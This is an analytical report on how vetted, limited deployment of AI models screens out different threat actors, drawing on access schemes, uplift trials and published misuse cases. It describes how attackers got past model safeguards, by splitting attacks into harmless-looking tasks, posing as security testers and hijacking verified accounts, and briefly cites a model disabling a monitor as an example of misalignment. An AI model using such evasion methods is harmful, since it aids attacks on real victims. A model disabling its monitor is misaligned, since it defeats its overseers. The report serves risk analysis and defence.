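# Which threat actors and risk types limited AI deployment screens out

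## What is limited deployment, and how are users vetted?

Limited deployment is the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to selected users rather than the public. Developers vet these users before giving them access, checking who they are, whom they work for and what they want the model for. The practice drew wide attention in April 2026 with Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), under which the American developer gave only about fifty organisations access to a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. OpenAI also runs an access scheme, and the US government has since set up its own.

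How much danger such a scheme removes depends on the source of the danger. Vetting applicants does not work equally well against a lone fraudster, a foreign intelligence service, a disgruntled employee, a thief with a copy of the model, and a model that misbehaves unprompted. A plausible first guess is that vetting screens out malicious users with few resources, leaves states, insiders and thieves largely unaffected, and does little about misbehaving models or accidents. Testing that guess requires details of what the schemes check and a way to compare different kinds of threat.

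### Between internal use and public release

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats access to AI models as a spectrum. Every model begins in internal deployment, where the developer uses it for research, coding or testing. In the middle are hosted services, where users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. At the far end are open-weight models. Anyone may download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run them without the developer. Zhang considers the public release of weights the most important break in the spectrum. After it, the developer can no longer tighten filters, watch usage, close an account or switch the model off.

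Limited deployment is one step more open than internal use, but the developer still controls who gets access. It takes two forms. Sometimes the developer withholds the whole model from the public, as Anthropic did in April. More often now, the public gets the model with its safeguards on, and only vetted users get it with some of them off. Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or make a system block them. In this second form, vetting restricts only what the removed safeguards would block, and someone who fails the checks can still use the public version.

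Limited deployment predates the current schemes. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 while sharing it with partners, citing concerns about disinformation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the 2026 programmes as consolidating that approach and notes that some observers saw the withholding of Mythos as a publicity stunt. Commercial motives may well play a part, but the developers also give reasons that are sound on their own.

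### Why developers hold models back

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. Zhang quotes this address and notes that Anthropic admitted in the same month that, even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4.6 was still on public sale, so failure to rule out a danger has not been enough by itself to make a developer restrict access.

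Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, had the ability that the tests were designed to detect. Anthropic reported that it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, made general release conditional on highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

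Attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A security engineer needs a working exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious, and a criminal needs one to attack. A safeguard based only on the request must therefore refuse both or serve both. Vetting adds information about who is asking. This is the best argument for it, but the information is only as reliable as the checks that produce it.

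Anthropic also expected other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before then. OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was based more on uncertainty. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) judged the model to be below OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber risk, but added that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI gave that uncertainty and the size of the jump in ability as its reason for a phased release, which the US government had also requested.

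### Who gets in

Anthropic first chose its users by what they protect. Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Each had to meet the company's security requirements, and a successful attack on any of the newcomers' code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing users this way almost automatically excludes malicious strangers, but it also excludes nearly every honest user.

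There was no open application process at that stage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access. OpenAI, however, was already taking applications through Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme it now calls Daybreak. By September 2026 the scheme served thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). In October, Anthropic introduced its own three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak describe the current terms.

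| Tier | Who may apply | What it opens | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Photo ID or business registration; account of the work |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Evidence of a testing record; declared background checks |
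| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests on power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers | In-depth review together with the US government |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organisations and adults | Fewer refusals from some general models, for defensive work | Identity or organisation checks; intended use |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Specialised cyber models, exploit development | Separate approval and stronger verification |

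The lowest tiers are now fairly open. In April, only about fifty organisations had access to a Mythos model. Since October, independent researchers with a paid subscription, a passport and a description of their security work have been able to apply for access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The model they receive still blocks much offensive work, which Anthropic reserves for higher tiers.

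Identity is the easiest thing to check. Individuals who apply to Anthropic must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also requires a government ID, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the company runs know-your-customer screening, the kind of check banks make on new clients. OpenAI's individual members must also register a physical security key, which makes their accounts hard to hijack.

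For organisations, vetting checks whether the employer is real and does the work it describes. Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number. In its Red Team tier, it also asks for evidence it can trace to an independent source, such as a public registry or a certification directory. A small testing firm without the usual industry accreditations can still qualify if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. These requirements would stop most impostors who act on impulse, but would be much less of an obstacle to a patient one with money.

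An applicant's purpose is harder to verify, since much of the evidence is their own description of the work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists citizenship among its published criteria, though a passport reveals it and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. In June 2026, however, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models.

Much of this vetting covers organisations rather than their individual users. Anthropic asks firms in its upper tiers to attest that they run background checks on their staff, and does not describe running such checks itself. Once it has approved a firm, the firm's administrator can add users from the team named in the application, up to the cap, without applying again. A vetted user in these tiers is therefore often someone whose employer has vouched for them. OpenAI warns in its application form, *Request Daybreak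 Access*, that the added checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It also found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to apply again.

The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol differed in that the government was involved in selecting users. OpenAI described the first users as trusted partners whose participation it had shared with the government. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the roughly 20 users, and The Next Web (2026) wrote that officials had approved each one individually. The arrangement was short-lived for that model, which OpenAI now offers to ordinary customers with standard safeguards, but it set a pattern. Two people quoted in CNBC's *The Trump administration is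 now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said that by July the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

Nobody outside government can assess how well that filter works. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that companies are eager to join, though the administration has not explained its entry rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that officials had not published the testing framework they completed in August. RUSI makes the same complaint about the whole field, saying that each laboratory sets its own access tiers and that those excluded have no clear recourse.

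### What happens after admission

Controls continue after admission, and some may matter more than the entry checks. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and has people review the requests that automated systems flag. It bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time. OpenAI limits use to systems that the member owns or has explicit permission to test, and an individual who turns off the required account security can lose approval.

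The monitoring has gaps. An organisation already exempt from Anthropic's retention rules can join the programme and leave no stored record of its internal use. Members of OpenAI's Daybreak may likewise obtain zero data retention separately. Large customers have good reasons for wanting this, since their requests may contain their own unpatched flaws. But a developer that keeps no record is less likely to spot a pattern across many requests that look innocent individually.

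Both companies also let outsiders benefit from their models without giving them direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model. A customer who receives only a suggested patch or an alert cannot do this. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for partner firms, in which a consultancy uses the model on a client's behalf, within a defined scope, and the client never gets access to the model. Both arrangements limit what an unvetted person can do rather than trying to verify their identity.

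### Whom and what the checks would have to stop

Vetting examines people, so it most directly addresses misuse risk, the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to do harm. Misalignment risk is the risk that the model itself takes harmful actions its developer and users did not want, such as disabling a monitor to finish a task. Accident risk is the risk of harm from mistakes, without a malicious user or a misaligned model. For example, an engineer could lose live data by giving an AI agent the password to the live database instead of the test copy.

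The people behind misuse differ mainly in resources and position. Low-resource actors are individuals or small groups with little money, skill or organisation. State actors are government bodies, or groups working for them, with staff, money and time. Insiders have legitimate access, whether at the developer, a contractor or a vetted organisation. Thieves want the model for themselves, and may copy its weights or use distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

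*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, sets out a standard scale for attackers' resources. The scale has five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), which are used to work out what protection a developer needs against each kind of attacker.

| Level | Kind of operation | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
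| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 leading specialists, years, up to $1 billion |

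The OC levels rate individual operations, so one intelligence service may mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND designed the levels for theft, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses them for the theft of research know-how. The levels fit misuse less well. Zhang separates six attributes of a threat actor: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. A biologist acting alone has an OC1 budget but may still be far more dangerous with a capable model than a well-funded gang that knows no biology.

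### Three tests and the sum behind them

Vetting stops an actor only if the actor must go through the vetted channel, vetting can distinguish them from honest users, and they lack a good substitute.

The question about the channel comes first because vetting users does not stop someone who gets access another way, such as through stolen weights, a job at the developer or a colleague's login. Some outsiders were using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

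To tell honest users from malicious ones, vetting needs a trait that differs between them and shows up in documents. A genuine passport proves who someone is but not what they intend, so an identity check works partly by deterring people who do not want their name on file. Even a perfect filter achieves little if the people it rejects can use something nearly as good, such as an open-weight model.

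These questions correspond to the factors in a simple sum for the harm to expect from misuse:

Expected misuse harm = Σ (number who would try × chance of access × uplift × harm)

The sum runs over the types of actor. Uplift is how much the model raises a person's chance of success compared with their chance without it, and harm is the damage if they succeed. Vetting changes only the chance of access, and how far that chance falls depends on the channel and the ability to tell actors apart. A substitute lowers uplift. If an equally good model is freely available, the restricted one provides almost no uplift, so keeping people away from it prevents almost no harm.

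Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 low-resource actors would try to misuse a model. Each has a 90% chance of getting access, which raises their chance of success by one percentage point, and each success causes 1 unit of harm. Their expected harm is 9 units. Suppose also that five state actors would try, each with an 80% chance of access, an uplift of two points and a harm of 100 units per success. Their expected harm is 8 units. If vetting cuts the first group's chance of access to 5% and the second's to 70%, total expected harm falls by more than half, from 17 units to 7.5, and states account for 7 of the remaining units. The real proportions are an empirical question, and a small change in the assumed harm from a state operation would substantially change the result.

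Limited deployment can also reduce risk in ways other than vetting. Logging may discourage some people from trying, and the safeguards kept in place for vetted users reduce uplift. Fixing flaws limits what any attacker can achieve, whether an amateur, a thief or a state, and whichever model they use. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. The benefit of fixing them comes from giving defenders a head start, not from vetting.

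The sum also tends to overstate the benefit of vetting, because it multiplies averages within each type of actor, as though the people who pass the checks were typical of those who try. Someone who can set up a credible company, wait a year and recruit two certified testers is likely to be more capable than the applicants who were turned away, and to do more damage with the model. If vetting excludes 95% of a group, the remaining 5% may well account for much more than 5% of its expected harm.

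## Does vetting keep out malicious users with few resources?

Vetting should work best against lone fraudsters and small criminal gangs. Few of them work for a firm that tests computer security or studies pathogens, and few could produce a client to vouch for them. Giving a developer a passport scan also creates a lasting risk for anyone planning a crime. But turning these people away prevents harm only if the model would have helped them, so the benefit of vetting depends largely on what an unskilled person can do with AI.

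### What unskilled people gain from AI

Researchers have run controlled trials in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 biology novices hard questions about viruses, pathogens and laboratory methods. Some participants could use several leading language models from mid-2025, and the others had only the web. Ten participants without a science background switched between the two conditions from task to task over two months. The other 47, who could program, each worked under one condition, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

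With the models, novices had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's abstract describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was three to four times as high. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models averaged 28% and novices using the web averaged 5%. Experts without AI averaged 22%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

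A practised user might gain more than these participants did, since the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. About 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. However, all participants knew which condition they were in, and some had experience testing language models. The models also gave no advantage on a virology design task when the researchers supplied the key scientific paper. The most important limitation is that all of the work was done on a computer.

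Laboratory work is harder to learn from a chatbot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. Without human guidance, they had to work out how to do five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use leading language models with their safety filters switched off, and the rest had only the web. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

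The models may still have helped. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and more of them learned to grow cells, 69% against 55%, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial gain. So few people finished in either group that the trial had little power to detect a difference between them. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

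Planning an attack falls somewhere between answering questions and doing lab work. In the largest of these trials, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) asked 527 people with little or no relevant training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Most participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped to write.

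Gupta and colleagues set a demanding test for a "material" gain. It had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who used the model from the outset and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Only radiological plans passed. In every field, though, the experts judged that some model-assisted plans contained expert-level instruction, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. After Amazon strengthened the model's safeguards, the radiological gain fell below the threshold on retesting. An earlier RAND exercise, with models from the summer of 2023, had found no significant difference between teams with and without a model.

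Nobody carried out any of these plans, and the link between trials and real events is uncertain even for laboratory work. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* notes that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate the real effect. A more important limitation for assessing vetting is that all three 2026 trials compared a model with the web. Limited deployment denies rejected applicants only the advantage that the restricted model has over the best model they can still use, and none of the trials measured that advantage. The novices in the Scale AI trial were using models that anyone could buy.

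Computer crime needs no laboratory, and the evidence about it comes from real attacks. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group whose own skill AWS rated as low to medium. In less than six weeks in January and February 2026, the attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a company's network, in over 55 countries. The attacker got in by trying common passwords on devices whose login pages were open to the internet. At least two commercial AI services helped the attacker write tools and plan break-ins on a scale that AWS thought would once have required a much larger and more skilled team.

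Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a single French-speaking activist who used Claude in spring 2026 to target 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14 of them. The activist exploited a previously undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress, stole records that included people's political opinions, and built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. Attackers can also buy such help. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes AI-generated ransomware offered as a service, and according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the underground market in AI tools matured in 2025 and made crime easier for people with little skill or money.

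Companies chose which of these cases to publish, so the cases can't show how common such attackers are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. It scores each account's risk based on the person behind it, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with a score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample leaves out malicious users Anthropic didn't detect.

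Technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score in that sample (r = 0.28). ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* reports that the least skilled people used about 16 distinct attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. If public models already narrow the gap between amateurs and professionals that much, the least skilled people may gain the most from a stronger model.

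AWS found that the firewall attacker, a person or group, largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. They couldn't write custom exploits or adapt when a plan went wrong, and they gave up when a target had installed its security updates. Mythos Preview is good at finding and exploiting flaws, so a model like it would have supplied the skill this attacker lacked. This is the strongest reason to think that keeping such a model from low-resource actors is worthwhile.

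### What a criminal would have to show

An impostor would need money and about a year to meet the business requirements of Anthropic's upper tiers. The firewall attacker left attack plans, passwords and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, which suggests they wouldn't keep a fake company running that long.

The tiers open to individuals are easier to enter, and some criminals could describe their security work truthfully. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected "bug bounties" (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into. An applicant with that history would have a real record of helping companies, and no document would show the break-ins until the police uncovered them.

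Criminals can also get around identity checks. Another group in the report, of Russian-speaking criminals seeking money, lured people to fake verification pages that passed their details to the real service. The victims completed genuine identity checks, and the group kept the verified sessions. It also ran automated sign-ups that got past identity verification at exchanges and marketplaces, and stored the approved accounts. The report contains no evidence that anyone has used these methods against a vetted-access programme, but criminals who already use them on financial services would need few new skills to try.

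The best direct evidence that restricting access works also comes from this group of persistent, capable criminals. They wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, presumably because they thought it was better than the models they could already use. They tried more than a dozen ways to reach it and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. They obtained other customers' keys to ordinary models but never got the unreleased one.

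Anthropic also reports that, of the misuse cases it describes from December 2025 to August 2026, none involved its Fable or Mythos-class models except for one case of distillation. This record is limited evidence for vetting, because Fable 5 was on public sale for part of that time and its safeguards may explain the record instead. Fable was also on the market only briefly, because Anthropic took it offline days after its release to comply with the US government's order. Anthropic also cannot report misuse that it failed to detect. A group on the chat platform Discord, for example, used Mythos Preview.

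### Stolen and resold accounts

Many low-resource actors use somebody else's account instead of applying to a developer for their own. They usually steal an API key, a long password that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Customers leave these keys exposed in mobile apps, public code and chatbots, and thieves search for them systematically. One French-speaking operator in Anthropic's September report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for secrets like these. The activist who targeted European politics ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic mixed with the rightful owners' traffic.

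A stolen key can be sold, and an attack that uses it is billed to the victim and recorded under the victim's name. Brokers sell keys to resellers, who offer cheap access to models and replace each key when it stops working. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a parallel trade in which criminals register accounts in bulk and exploit free trials to get anonymous access to premium models. People who want to distil a model also use similar networks of fraudulent accounts.

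Buyers in the black market for AI are easy to cheat. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted access to Claude that ran on a different model, while its software stole the customers' logins. Security Affairs' report on Google's findings describes Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a custom-built criminal AI but which combined commercial and open-source tools. An amateur who pays for a forbidden model may well get an ordinary one and have no recourse.

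This makes bans and regional blocks on public models fairly weak, but it weakens a limited deployment much less, because a stolen key gives access only to what its owner may use. To reach a restricted model, a thief needs a vetted member's credentials. These are scarcer, and their misuse should be easier to spot if the developer keeps logs and knows what the member normally does. However, Anthropic warns that criminal groups are trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

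Their chances improve as a programme grows. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each member organisation has a 0.5% chance in any year of losing credentials that a thief could use, and that these losses are independent of one another. The chance of at least one loss in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of members. With 50 members, about the size of Glasswing at its launch, the chance is 22%. With 200 it is 63%, and with the 2,000 organisations and workspaces in OpenAI's scheme it is close to certainty. One stolen login doesn't give every amateur access, and the developer can cancel it. But an occasional leak becomes a normal running cost for a scheme of that size, and the speed at which the developer notices matters more than the entry checks.

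### Open-weight models and the public version

Someone who can't get a restricted model may settle for an open-weight model that is nearly as good. Users can remove the built-in safeguards of open-weight models by training them further. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that these models trailed the best closed ones by six months to a year. Zhang, who wrote the threat-actor taxonomy, notes that the International AI Safety Report repeated this figure in 2026. By that estimate, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April 2026, would appear between about October 2026 and April 2027.

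The lag between closed and open-weight models varies by ability. Zhang cites DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2025 that beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks. On a test of practical biological knowledge, OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's leading closed model of the time. Open-weight models may take longer to catch up at writing exploits against well-defended systems than at answering test questions, in which case vetting would withhold something useful for longer. Even so, vetting that relies on the lag to keep out low-resource actors will eventually stop working, and the developer doesn't control when.

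Criminals also switch from one closed model to another. Anthropic found a reseller platform for life scientists that automatically used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. Its customers were professional researchers, some with links to military institutes, but an amateur can switch models by hand. One company's restrictions therefore stop low-resource actors only to the extent that other companies with comparable models apply similar restrictions.

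Sometimes the developer itself provides the substitute. On 9 June 2026, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5 has safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic says they greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. It also limits many biological queries that could serve good or bad ends. People whom vetting would reject could now use most of the model's abilities, with only the safeguards blocking the rest.

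After that date, vetting was only as strong as the safeguards on the public version. An amateur who can get Fable 5 to write an exploit doesn't need to pass an identity check. Anthropic's September report describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts to build spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. That happened on older models with weaker protection, but splitting up a task takes more patience than skill, so amateurs can learn it.

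The Winnipeg Free Press reported in June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, that Alex Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model. Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who now works for the AI security company Corridor, found no risks in Fable 5 that were absent from other public models, including Chinese ones. A broad group of security experts also criticised the government order that had led Anthropic to withdraw the model. If these critics are right, blocking Fable 5 did almost nothing to stop criminals with few resources, who could switch to another model the same day.

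Stamos was talking about Fable 5 with its safeguards on, though, not Mythos Preview. Anthropic was trying to build a public version that adds no new risk, so Stamos's finding is some evidence that the safeguards worked. It doesn't show how much more an attacker could do without them, but the flaws Anthropic reported finding with Mythos Preview suggest that in April 2026 it was a great deal more. The objection is strong against restricting the public version and much weaker against vetting for the full model. It will get stronger as other companies and open-weight developers catch up.

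### What a head start is worth

Supporters of limited deployment can accept that vetting is a temporary barrier, because they think it only has to last long enough for defenders to repair flaws first. Guru and colleagues add that Anthropic also uses this time to study what the restricted model can do and design safeguards before wider release. On this argument, vetting can have a lasting effect on amateurs even if they eventually get around it, because their targets will be harder to attack by then.

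Suppose, for illustration, that low-resource attackers with an unrestricted model would cause 2 units of harm a month for two years, or 48 units in all. Vetting that keeps them out for six months avoids 12 units. If defenders use those six months to make repairs that cut all later harm by a quarter, that avoids another 9 units over the remaining 18 months, for a total of 21. The repairs keep reducing harm after an equivalent model becomes available, when the vetting itself no longer does.

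The firewall case supports the argument in one respect. Security updates helped defeat the attacker, who moved on to easier targets instead of persisting. An intelligence service might have looked for another way in. Routine repairs are most likely to stop amateurs who depend on automated tools, so a head start for defenders should work best against them.

In the same case, AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited any flaw in the firewalls. Weak passwords and exposed login pages were enough, and better bug-finding doesn't fix those. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but finding a flaw makes people safer only once the supplier has issued a fix and customers have installed it. According to Anthropic's September report, criminals already race to exploit flaws after a fix is released but before many users have installed it. A published fix helps attackers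 locate the weakness, and AI helps them turn that knowledge into an attack more quickly. A burst of fixes could therefore put organisations that are slow to install them in more danger for a while.

A head start is worth less in biology than in software, because a software company can update millions of machines in a day, while vaccines and treatments take far longer. Some of the viruses that people have asked Claude about have no approved treatment, such as chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks or months of severe pain. If the dangerous ability is knowledge about pathogens, defenders can use the time gained from vetting mostly for better safeguards and slow preparations, and controls on materials and equipment matter more. Fortunately, biology is also the area where the laboratory trials leave the most doubt about whether an amateur could use the knowledge.

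### Honest users who look the same on paper

Many honest people share the features that identify a low-resource criminal. An independent security researcher may have no employer, no certificates and little to show except a list of reported bugs, which the extortionist with the bug bounties could also provide. A student or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software has the same problem. Some researchers publish under pseudonyms for good reasons and don't want to hand over a passport. Others live where a vetting scheme isn't available.

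Because honest applicants greatly outnumber malicious ones, even a good filter rejects far more honest people than malicious ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 individuals apply and 50 of them mean harm. A filter that turns away 95% of the malicious applicants and only 30% of the honest ones rejects about 48 malicious people and 2,985 honest ones, a ratio of more than 60 honest people to each malicious one. That may be justified if one criminal with the model could do great damage. But the rejected researchers would have found and reported flaws, so excluding them reduces the intended benefit of the head start.

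Biologists face a similar difficulty because much of their work could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic's September report describes scientists who used Claude to plan experiments on dangerous viruses, but states that it is not claiming they intended harm. If a developer cannot determine a researcher's purpose from their conversations, it is unlikely to do so from an application form. A biologist who asks similar questions but works outside a recognised institution can offer little more than a personal assurance of good intent.

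Developers can lower the entry requirements, as Anthropic did in October 2026 when it let individuals apply, but each such change also lets in a few more people like the extortionist. The compromise is to give individuals only part of the model's abilities, which leaves honest independent researchers with weaker tools than employees of large companies.

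## Does it stop states, and how much does that matter?

A government agency can easily produce the documents that an honest independent researcher lacks. It can register a company, hire certified staff, find a client to give a reference and wait a year for the business to look established. Vetting is therefore probably much less effective against state actors than against amateurs. But operators working for states have gone to some trouble to use commercial AI models from countries where the developers don't sell them, so the models are evidently useful to them. A barrier that slows them down or forces them to take bigger risks might still prevent a good deal of harm.

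### Espionage through Claude

The best-documented case dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded, and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of which data to take.

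The group had written software that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate on its own. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for security testing.

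Claude is trained to refuse openly malicious work, so the operators claimed to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. That worked long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection. The company spent ten days mapping the operation while it banned accounts and notified victims. Claude's errors also hindered the attackers. It sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

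Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that state-backed hackers and criminals increasingly let AI run large parts of an attack while people supervise. One Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic links to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The operator also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design.

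A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations. Its members included two undergraduates. The group used Claude to look for unknown flaws in network equipment, and one automated workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but does not name a government agency behind it.

States also used Claude for office work and engineering. A Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual for its staff on using AI in surveillance. Two linked units associated with Iran's security agencies used 16 accounts to build surveillance tools. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering on a platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service.

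Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. Reuters and CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reported on the same document, so they don't confirm it independently. Microsoft's own account of the Russian operator's hotel Wi-Fi attacks, published in July 2026, gives that case some outside support.

### From a public product to a closed programme

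Almost anyone in a supported country could buy the models these operators used, with no application or review, so the cases are only indirect evidence about a programme of about fifty organisations. The main barrier was that Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran. Operators got round it with rented servers in other countries, private networks that hid their location, resellers and accounts under false identities. None of these methods would have put an organisation on Anthropic's list for Project Glasswing.

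The cases also cover only operators Anthropic caught. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that the company sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated actors may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. An agency skilled enough to use a vetted account without detection would not appear in these cases either.

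The cases do show how persistent these operators are. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the reseller platform for life scientists, and the platform's operator was back within days. An account ban is a minor setback for such an operator, but losing a place in a vetted programme would be a much larger one, because a replacement would have to pass the checks again.

### Fronts, contractors and stolen logins

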